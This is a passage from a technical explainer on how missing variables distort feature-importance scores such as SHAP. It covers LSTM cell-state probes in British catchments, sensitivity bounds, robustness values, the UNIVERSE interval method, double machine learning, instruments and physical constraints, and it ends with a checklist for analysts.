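2. They froze the network and recorded its cell state $c_t$, a list of 64 numbers, for each catchment and day.
3. They fitted a linear regression, the probe, to predict a water store $s_t$ from those numbers: $\hat s_t=b+\beta^\top c_t$. One set of weights served all the catchments.

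For soil moisture at four depths, the median correlation between the probe's estimates and the target data was 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77, from the top layer to the deepest. For snow, in the 33 catchments with enough of it, the median was 0.84. (The paper equates this with 84% of the variance, but the square of 0.84 is about 71%.)

Control tests show how much of the probe's success is specific to a place and time. When Lees and colleagues paired one catchment's cell states with another's soil moisture, the correlation for the top layer fell from 0.88 to 0.72. Shifting the data by 180 days reduced it to 0.39. The first drop is modest because wet and dry spells affect much of Britain at once, so part of the probe's success comes from weather the catchments share.

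The target data were also simulated by a land-surface model driven by weather data, not measured directly, so the probe mostly compared two calculations based on weather. The median correlation with a satellite-based estimate of soil moisture was 0.64.

A network can calculate a store of water that isn't among its inputs, such as snowpack, by keeping a running total. Suppose 4 mm of precipitation falls as snow on each of ten freezing days, and each degree above zero melts 3 mm a day. On the first day at 6 °C, 18 of the 40 mm melts and 22 mm remains. This calculation needs only precipitation and temperature, so leaving snowpack out of the inputs doesn't make the predictions worse. SHAP would divide the credit for the resulting flow among the eleven days of weather, and snowpack would not appear in the ranking because it is not an input. A probe can detect the snowpack total in the network's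 internal state, which input scores do not report.

Lees and colleagues provide evidence that the LSTM's cell state contains information about snow and soil moisture. They conclude that the model learned a physically realistic link between weather and flow, but this goes further than their evidence. Showing that the prediction depends on that information would require changing the relevant numbers in the cell state and observing how the forecast changes. Bayati and colleagues found in North America that an LSTM can predict flow well and still respond to warmth in physically impossible ways.

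Later studies have found similar signals. In *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*, González Planet and Juez (2026) trained a water-conserving LSTM in four Pyrenean basins without giving it snow data, and found cells whose correlation with snow exceeded 0.5 in every basin. *Decoding LSTM to Reveal Baseflow Contributions in Fractured and Sedimentary Mountain Basins* (2026) reports strong correlations between an LSTM's internal states and the groundwater-fed part of streamflow in New Mexico. However, that network did receive snow data, and the groundwater figures came from another model.

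Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026) found in *The Unreliable Narrator* that retraining an LSTM with different software versions barely changed its accuracy in a catchment with flow records, but noticeably changed how its cell states varied over time. This undermines any claim that a particular cell represents the snowpack. It is less of a problem for probing, because a new probe can find the same information in a different arrangement of cells, and because Lees and colleagues got similar results when they retrained their network from another random start.

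### When the inputs carry no trace

A trained network's internal activity is a function of its inputs, $h=g(X)$. If a missing variable $Z$ is statistically independent of $X$, it is also independent of $h$, whatever $g$ is. For example, suppose a dam operator releases water on a schedule unrelated to the weather, the season or anything else in the data. The releases change the river's flow, but no probe can recover them from a network that receives only weather data. Training on flow records doesn't help, because the weather data contain no information about which days had releases.

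A probe can mislead when the network holds only a partial trace of the missing variable. In the snowmelt example, a network that receives only evaporative demand can estimate temperature as $0.8x$, so a probe for temperature would reach a correlation of 0.8, nearly as high as the one for British snow. The network would still respond to demand with the wrong sign. The probe's success, like credit from a conditional Shapley value, would not show that temperature affects the river.

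A probe also needs data on its target, so researchers cannot use one to search for a variable that nobody has thought of or measured. Sparse autoencoders do not need such data. They rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set, and researchers then examine when and where each pattern is active. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies the method to the weather model GraphCast. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) describes patterns in a weather model that correspond to European heatwaves and Pacific typhoons. The researchers confirmed their interpretation of the typhoon pattern by changing the model's internal activity.

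A pattern of this kind could suggest a variable missing from the analyst's list, such as a quantity that builds up all winter and disappears in spring. Someone would still have to recognise that quantity as snow, and the pattern could appear only if the inputs contained enough information to reconstruct the quantity.

### Finding faults and suggesting hypotheses

Defenders of importance scores can accept much of this criticism because they use the scores for other purposes. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact, but still consider the tools useful for debugging. They note that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works rather than how the world works. Kumar and colleagues also accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

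For debugging, explanations should be judged by how faithful they are to the model. In the snowmelt model with a downstream gauge, a forecaster can correctly conclude from the water level's high score that the model relies on a measurement that may arrive too late to be useful. The developer can confirm this reliance by changing the gauge reading or refitting the model without it. Such checks matter most for images. In the watermark study, the drop in accuracy on balanced data showed the networks' reliance on the watermark much more clearly than the attribution maps did.

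The scores can also help researchers decide what to investigate. Lees and colleagues propose using integrated gradients to find the most informative signals in a hydrological neural network, then working out what those signals represent, which might be the operation of a reservoir or a change of measuring equipment. In the British flood models, the scores for latitude and longitude give hydrologists a reason to ask what differs between places, and they can test their answers with new measurements.

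This works best when the proxy is an implausible cause. Readers are likely to question a high score for longitude, but a high score for temperature in an ozone model seems plausible even if it includes the effect of unrecorded emissions.

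## How to detect or bound the effect of a missing variable

Different causal structures can produce the same data, so no score computed from those data alone can show which structure is correct. Every remedy therefore requires further information or assumptions. Sensitivity analysis requires only a judgement about how strong a missing variable could be. Methods that adjust for confounders require data on them. Experiments and instruments require variation in a feature, and that variation must be unrelated to the missing variable. Physical constraints require a law to check the fitted model against.

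### How strong would the missing variable have to be?

An analyst who doesn't know how a missing variable affects the outcome or how it relates to the feature can still work out which combinations of the two would overturn the result. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) does this for a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher than others on a 0-to-1 index of attitudes towards peace. The missing variable might be living in the village centre, if people there were injured more often and also held different views. If living in the centre was 25 percentage points more common among the injured, central residents would have to score about 0.4 higher than their neighbours to explain away the estimated effect. Someone who knows how small and uniform these villages are can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

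This works for a yes-or-no variable, but wealth or political attitudes have no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore describe the missing variable by two shares. $R_D^2$ is the share of the variation in the feature that it explains, and $R_Y^2$ is the share of the outcome's remaining variation that it explains once the model has used its features. If the model has other features, both shares refer only to what those features leave unexplained. The size of the bias is then

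$$|\text{bias}|=\sqrt{R_Y^2\,\frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}}\times\frac{\text{sd of the outcome's residuals}}{\text{sd of the feature's residuals}}.$$

In the snowmelt example, temperature explains 64% of the variance of evaporative demand. It also explains 1.44 of the 1.64 of runoff variance that evaporative demand leaves unexplained, or 88%. The standard deviation is 1.28 for this unexplained part of runoff and 1 for evaporative demand, so the bias is $\sqrt{0.88\times0.64/0.36}\times1.28=1.6$, which equals the shift in the coefficient on evaporative demand from −1 to +0.6.

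An analyst without a temperature record can't fill in those shares, but can calculate the *robustness value*. This is the share that a missing variable would have to explain, of both the feature and the outcome, to bring the coefficient to zero. If the feature explains a share $R^2$ of the outcome's variance beyond the other features, and $f^2=R^2/(1-R^2)$, then

$$\mathrm{RV}=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right).$$

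For evaporative demand, $R^2$ is 0.18 and $f^2$ is 0.22, which gives a robustness value of 0.37. A variable that explains less than 37% of both the variation in demand and the remaining variation in runoff could not erase the coefficient. Temperature explains well over 37% of both. In the worst case, a variable that explained all of the remaining variation in runoff would need to explain only 18% of the variation in demand, a correlation of 0.42, to erase the coefficient.

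The robustness value is also 0.37 in the direct world, where nothing is biasing the coefficient. It measures how strong a confounder would have to be, not whether one exists. Collecting more data would not raise it, because it depends on the share of variance explained, not the sample size.

The calculation takes very little work. For any published regression, $f$ is the coefficient's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, and Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett (2024) provide free software, *sensemakr*, that does the remaining calculations. Few researchers do it, however. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at the 164 quantitative papers that three leading political science journals published in 2017. Of these, 64 clearly described a strategy for estimating causal effects without a randomised experiment, and only four of those 64 included a formal sensitivity analysis.

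### Judging what is plausible

The hard part is deciding whether a variable of the required strength could exist. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) points out that only the part of the variable that the recorded features don't explain matters. If a snowmelt model includes soil temperature, for example, the missing air temperature record may add little information.

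Researchers often judge a missing variable by comparing it with a recorded one. In Darfur, attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise had almost no information about whom they would hit, so a researcher could argue that no hidden variable predicts injury better than gender does. Cinelli and Hazlett turn such an argument into a formal bound. They warn against making the comparison informally, by looking up how strongly a recorded feature is associated with the outcome, because the missing variable distorts that association too.

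Economists have several other definitions of "as important as the recorded variables", each of which leads to a different robustness check. According to *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025), researchers can't determine which one is right from the data alone. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when the recorded controls are correlated with the missing variable. Such correlation is usual in environmental data, where almost every variable changes with the seasons.

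### A bound for flexible models

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the approach to random forests, neural networks and other flexible models. In the simplest version, the feature of interest has a constant slope and the other features can act in any way. The bias then satisfies

$$|\text{bias}|\le\rho\,\sqrt{R_Y^2\,\frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}}\times S.$$

$R_Y^2$ and $R_D^2$ are now the largest shares the analyst considers plausible. $S$ is the ratio of the two residual standard deviations, which the analyst can estimate from the data. The factor $\rho$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the errors that the omission causes in predicting the outcome correlate with those it causes in predicting the feature. This factor matters because an omitted variable can be strongly related to both the outcome and the feature without causing bias. For instance,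 if the feature is the square of a normally distributed hidden variable and the outcome depends on the hidden variable itself, the two kinds of error are uncorrelated.

An analyst with no opinion about $\rho$ or $R_Y^2$ can set both to 1 and judge only how strongly the missing variable correlates with the included one. Suppose a hydrologist knows from other basins that the correlation between temperature and evaporative demand does not exceed 0.8. The bias is then at most $\sqrt{0.64/0.36}\times1.28=1.7$, so the true coefficient lies between −1.1 and 2.3. If the hydrologist also knows that warmth melts snow and tends to accompany high demand, the bias must be positive, and the upper limit falls to 0.6.

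The bound is reliable only if the judgement behind it is sound. A hydrologist who assumed that temperature explains at most half of the remaining variation in runoff would get a range of −0.6 to 1.8, which excludes the true value of −1.

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the method to 401(k) plans, the tax-favoured retirement accounts that some American employers offer. In survey data from 1991, people eligible for a plan had \$19,559 more in net financial assets than people who were not. Adjusting for income, age, education and other recorded characteristics with random forests reduced the difference to about \$9,000. But firms that offer these plans may differ in ways the survey did not record, such as the matching contributions that many make to their employees' savings.

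The robustness value was 5.4%, this time for the point where the confidence interval would reach zero. To judge whether firm characteristics could be that strong, the researchers started from the fact that employers typically match contributions up to 5% of salary. Over three years, differences in the matched amount could account for about 3% of the total variation in assets, or 4% of the variation the model leaves unexplained. By similar reasoning, they allowed firm characteristics to explain 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. Both the 4% and the 3% are below 5.4%. Under these explicit assumptions, which readers can dispute, the bias could be as large as \$4,196, nearly half the estimate, and the lower confidence limit would still be \$2,497.

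### Why the bound does not cover SHAP

The theorem applies to *linear functionals* of the function that gives the average outcome. A functional is linear if its value for a sum of two functions is the sum of its values for each. The average slope and the average effect of a treatment both qualify. Donnelly and colleagues point out that this requirement excludes common importance scores. They describe SHAP as a quadratic functional and cite Verdinelli and Wasserman, whose Shapley values are based on explained variance. Doubling a function doubles its average slope but quadruples the variance it explains.

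The scores in a SHAP bar chart fail for a slightly different reason. They are averages of absolute values, so they are not additive. For example, two functions with slopes of +1 and −1 each get a positive score, but their sum gets zero. A signed SHAP value for a single prediction is additive, but the theorem also requires that a small average change in the function cause only a small change in the result. The signed value can violate this requirement because a flexible function can change a lot near one data point while hardly changing on average.

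In a linear model, a range for a feature's coefficient also gives a range for its SHAP values, because each SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. If the coefficient of evaporative demand lies between −1.1 and 2.3, its bar in the SHAP importance chart could have any length from 0 to 1.8. The model without temperature gives a length of 0.48, and the correct length is 0.80.

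### UNIVERSE: from a set of good models to an interval

Donnelly and colleagues developed a method, UNIVERSE, that works for almost any importance score. One of their examples shows why a bound on a single coefficient may not be enough. $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and a hidden variable $U$ are independent coin flips. When $U$ is 0, the outcome is 1 if $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ. When $U$ is 1, the outcome is 1 if $X_1$ and $X_3$ differ. Without $U$, no model can be right more than 75% of the time, and a model can reach 75% using either $X_1$ and $X_2$ or $X_1$ and $X_3$. The LOCO scores of $X_2$ and $X_3$ are therefore both zero, although the outcome depends on both.

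The method uses the Rashomon set, the collection of all models in a class whose error is below some threshold:

1. **Hold the missing variable fixed.** At each value $u$ of the missing variable, the average outcome depends only on the recorded features. Call that function $f_u$. In the coin example there are two, one for each value of $U$.
2. **Limit how badly these functions can predict.** The analyst assumes that each $f_u$, applied to everyone and not just to the cases it describes, has an error of at most $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$. Every $f_u$ in the chosen class of models then belongs to the Rashomon set with that threshold, which the analyst can compute without knowing $u$.
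3. **Raise the threshold** to allow for the limited sample and for the penalty on complexity that existing algorithms need. Otherwise the set could miss some of the $f_u$.
4. **Score the feature in every model in the set,** and take the lowest and highest scores.
5. **Widen the interval** by $\alpha$, the sampling error of the scores, and by $\tau_j$, which covers differences between groups.

With $\Phi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, and $\hat{\mathcal R}$ for the enlarged set, the result is

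$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\Phi_j(f)-\tau_j-\alpha,\;\;\max_{f\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\Phi_j(f)+\tau_j+\alpha\Bigr].$$

The term $\tau_j$ is needed because a function can rely on a feature more in one group than in another. Suppose the outcome equals $X_1$ in one hidden group, while in the other it is 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ and 0 when they match. The function "predict $X_1$" is always right in the first group, and shuffling $X_1$ would make half its predictions wrong. In the second group it is right half the time, whether or not $X_1$ is shuffled. The permutation importance of $X_1$ is therefore 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second, so $\tau_1$ must be at least 0.5.

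A strong missing variable makes the interval wide. Donnelly and colleagues developed the method for classification, but the same reasoning applies to the snowmelt model. On days of average temperature, expected runoff is $-x$. Applied to all days, that equation has a mean squared error of 4.2, more than twice the error from predicting average runoff every day. A set of straight lines large enough to include that equation includes lines with every slope from −1 to 2.2. This interval contains the true slope but does not show whether it is positive or negative.

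### Tests with a known answer

To check the intervals, Donnelly and colleagues needed data with realistic features whose true importance was known. They took four public datasets, on reoffending, student dropout, loan repayment and wine quality, and split each in half. They fitted a small decision tree to each half, without letting the second tree use the first tree's features, and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. Then they recombined the halves and hid which half each row came from.

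They drew 100 random samples at each of six sizes, from 100 to 500,000 rows. In all four datasets, the interval consistently met the target of containing the true importance at least 80% of the time. Every correction was necessary. When they allowed for the choice of model but not for sampling error in the scores, the intervals from samples of more than 10,000 rows never covered the importance for both trees.

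The tests are better evidence for the theorem than for what an analyst could achieve, because the researchers supplied the true values of $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ and $\tau_j$. With real data, an analyst would have to guess both values for a variable nobody has recorded, and the guarantee no longer holds if either guess is too low. The hidden variable, which half of the data a row came from, was also fairly mild. It changes how the features relate to the outcome, but unless the rows were in some meaningful order, it is not correlated with the features, unlike temperature in the snowmelt example.

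### Could a bank do without the risk score?

The credit case shows how to use the method without knowing either quantity. The loan data, from the credit-scoring company FICO, include an external risk estimate, a score that banks often pay for. This score remains important in every near-optimal model of the recorded features. But the data do not include income, and Donnelly and colleagues asked how important a missing feature would have to be before the risk score might be unnecessary.

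Their best small decision tree was wrong for 29% of applicants. As they raised the threshold step by step, the lower end of the interval for the risk score fell, and it reached zero at a threshold of 32% even with $\tau_j$ set to zero. Allowing for differences between hidden groups brought it to zero at a lower threshold.

So the risk score's importance is secure only if the analyst can argue that the functions $f_u$ would all have error rates below 32%, which is only slightly above the best tree's 29%. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other, more interpretable features could easily replace the score. Their calculation shows only that the data can't rule out an importance of zero once a moderately strong variable is missing. Testing whether income or any other missing variable would actually replace the score requires data on that variable.

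UNIVERSE also takes a lot of computation. Listing every good model is feasible for small decision trees, and the main tests used trees at most three levels deep with no more than eight features. The researchers repeated these tests for random forests using an approximate method. They left neural networks and continuous outcomes, such as river flow, to future work.

### Which recorded variables are confounders?

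When the confounders are in the data, *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to identify which ones matter. The players are the recorded covariates, and the payoff is the bias removed by adjusting for a given subset of them. The values therefore divide up the bias in an estimated treatment effect rather than a model's prediction.

In an invented example, death rates are 10 percentage points higher among patients who received a procedure than among those who didn't. The gap is 9 points after adjusting for age, 4 after adjusting for the severity of the illness, and 3 after adjusting for both. If 3 is the true effect, the raw comparison has a bias of 7 points. Adjusting for severity removes 6 points of bias and adjusting for age removes 1, whichever is done first. Their Shapley values are therefore 6 and 1, which add up to the total bias of 7.

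The method found the right variables where the answer was known. In simulated data with 17 covariates, it ranked the five real confounders highest. In an HIV trial that had assigned treatments at random, all the values were close to zero, as they should be. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, a standard illness-severity score was among the leading confounders, while the patient's identification number, which the researchers had added as a check, had a value near zero.

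ConfoundingSHAP can't reveal a missing variable. It treats the estimate that adjusts for every recorded covariate as the truth, so the remaining bias is zero by definition. If the records in the invented example lacked another sign of frailty and the true effect were −2, the values would still be 6 and 1. Brockschmidt and colleagues state this assumption and describe sensitivity analysis as a complement. The two work well together because the strongest recorded confounders suggest what kind of missing variable to worry about and what to measure next time.

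### Double machine learning

Once the confounders are on record, double machine learning can adjust for them without assuming that they act linearly. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest from the possible confounders, and keep the residuals.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and keep those residuals too.
3. Regress the outcome's residuals on the feature's residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

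In the snowmelt example with a temperature record, the first model predicts demand as $0.8z$ and the second predicts runoff as $1.2z$. The residuals are $x-0.8z$ for demand and $-(x-0.8z)+\varepsilon$ for runoff, so regressing the runoff residuals on the demand residuals gives a slope of −1, the true effect of demand on runoff.

In the simulated subscription business, Dillon and colleagues applied the method to advertising spend and correctly found no evidence of an effect on renewal, with a p-value of 0.85. The customer's need for the product was not recorded, but it influences advertising spend only through monthly usage, which the company records, so adjusting for usage removes the influence of need. The method also requires some variation in advertising spend that the other features can't predict. In the simulation, this comes mainly from a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, which provides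 enough variation with 10,000 customers.

The method gave the wrong sign for discounts because discounts depend directly on need, which no recorded feature fully captures. The residuals of both models therefore still contain the influence of need, and the third step attributes that influence to the discount.

An analyst who is unsure whether to adjust for a feature is generally safer doing so, according to Dillon and colleagues, because leaving out a confounder tends to create effects that don't exist, while unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real ones. This advice does not hold for colliders or for effects of the outcome, such as the downstream water level.

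### Experiments

Dillon and colleagues write that when a confounder is hidden and has no good stand-in, the only way to identify an effect is to create or exploit some randomness. A randomised experiment makes the covariance between the feature and every other prior cause zero, whether or not anyone has thought of that cause. Because this covariance is a factor in the omitted-variable formula, the bias is also zero. If the subscription company assigned discounts by lottery for a few months, the discount would be independent of need in those data, as the economy was in the simulation. Even ordinary SHAP values from a model trained on those data would then be far more trustworthy.

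An experiment measures an effect in the people or places that took part. If the effect depends on an unrecorded variable that is more common elsewhere, the effect there will differ. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to generalizing a trial's result to another population.

### Instruments and other partial randomness

Nobody can randomise the evaporative demand of a river basin, but nature sometimes provides part of an experiment. An *instrument* is a variable that changes the feature, affects the outcome only through that feature, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. Wind meets all three conditions in the snowmelt example. The instrumental estimate divides the covariance of wind and runoff by the covariance of wind and demand:

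$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(W,Y)}{\mathrm{cov}(W,X)}=\frac{-0.5}{0.5}=-1.$$

That is the true effect of demand, and the calculation uses no temperature data. A model that included wind as another feature gave demand a coefficient of +1.13, so the improvement comes from what the hydrologist knows about wind, not from the wind record itself.

We can't confirm that knowledge from the same data. If windy days were slightly cooler, with a correlation of −0.1 between wind and temperature, the covariance of wind and runoff would be $-0.5-0.2=-0.7$ and the estimate would be −1.4. The error of 0.2 doubles because the formula divides it by 0.5, and a weaker instrument would magnify it more.

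The slides *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity analysis of Instrumental Variables* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2021) discuss a well-known instrument, David Card's use of distance to the nearest college to estimate the effect of schooling on wages when ability is unmeasured. Students who grow up far from a college face higher costs, so they tend to get less education. If proximity affects earnings only through education, and nothing else links proximity to earnings, each year of schooling raises earnings by an estimated 13.2%. But college towns may differ from other places in many ways. *Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) measures how much such a hidden difference could matter by how much it would improve predictions of the instrument, the feature and the outcome.

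A company can also create its own instrument. Dillon and colleagues suggest sending randomly chosen customers an email encouraging them to try a new feature, which will prompt some of them to do so. They also mention two other designs that exploit partial randomness. If a treatment reaches different groups at different times, an analyst can compare how their outcomes change. If customers qualify for it above a cut-off, such as revenue of \$5,000 a month, an analyst can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, because the two groups are similar.

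### Physical constraints

Physics can rule out some of the worlds that fit the data. Evaporation can't add water to a basin, so the coefficient can't be positive. This excludes the direct world and lowers the upper limit of the earlier range from 0.6 to 0, leaving the lower limit at −1.1.

The robustness value can also help identify a missing variable when a coefficient has a physically impossible sign. Here the fitted coefficient is +0.6 but physically must be zero or negative, so something is wrong with the model. If the cause is a missing variable, it must explain more than 37% of the variation in demand or more than 37% of the remaining variation in runoff, because a variable weaker on both counts could not have raised the coefficient that far. Few variables are that strong, and air temperature would be the first candidate.

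Building the constraint into the model is of limited help. If the analyst refits the snowmelt model and forbids positive coefficients, the best fit gives demand a coefficient of exactly zero. The impossible sign, which was evidence of a problem, is gone, and a real driver now looks useless. A constraint does more when it specifies a mechanism, as the built-in link between evaporative demand and evaporation did in Wi and Steinschneider's study of the Great Lakes.

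Most fields have no law as firm as the conservation of water. No economic law rules out a discount putting customers off, so the wrong sign in the subscription data would look odd but not impossible.

### Before publishing a ranking

An analyst who is about to publish a list of "the most important drivers" can work through these steps, most of which take an afternoon:

1. **Name the score.** For SHAP, state whether the values are marginal or conditional. Remove any feature that the outcome affects.
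2. **List the missing drivers before looking at the ranking.** For each one, note which features it is probably correlated with and in which direction it would push their scores.
3. **Look for signs of omission.** Plot the residuals over time and space, and refit the model as groups of features are added, to see whose scores collapse.
4. **Check the direction of each response** against physics or professional practice. A bar chart hides the sign, so use a plot of the response or the coefficient.
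5. **Report a robustness value for every feature the text will discuss,** from a linear or partly linear model, beside a reasoned estimate of how strong the likeliest missing driver is. For a classification problem with few features, a UNIVERSE interval can do the same for the importance score itself, provided that the paper states the assumed $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ and $\tau_j$.
6. **Look for an experiment or an instrument** for the features at the top of the list. If there is none, and a plausible missing variable exceeds the robustness value, write that the model relies on evaporative demand, not that evaporative demand drives the river.
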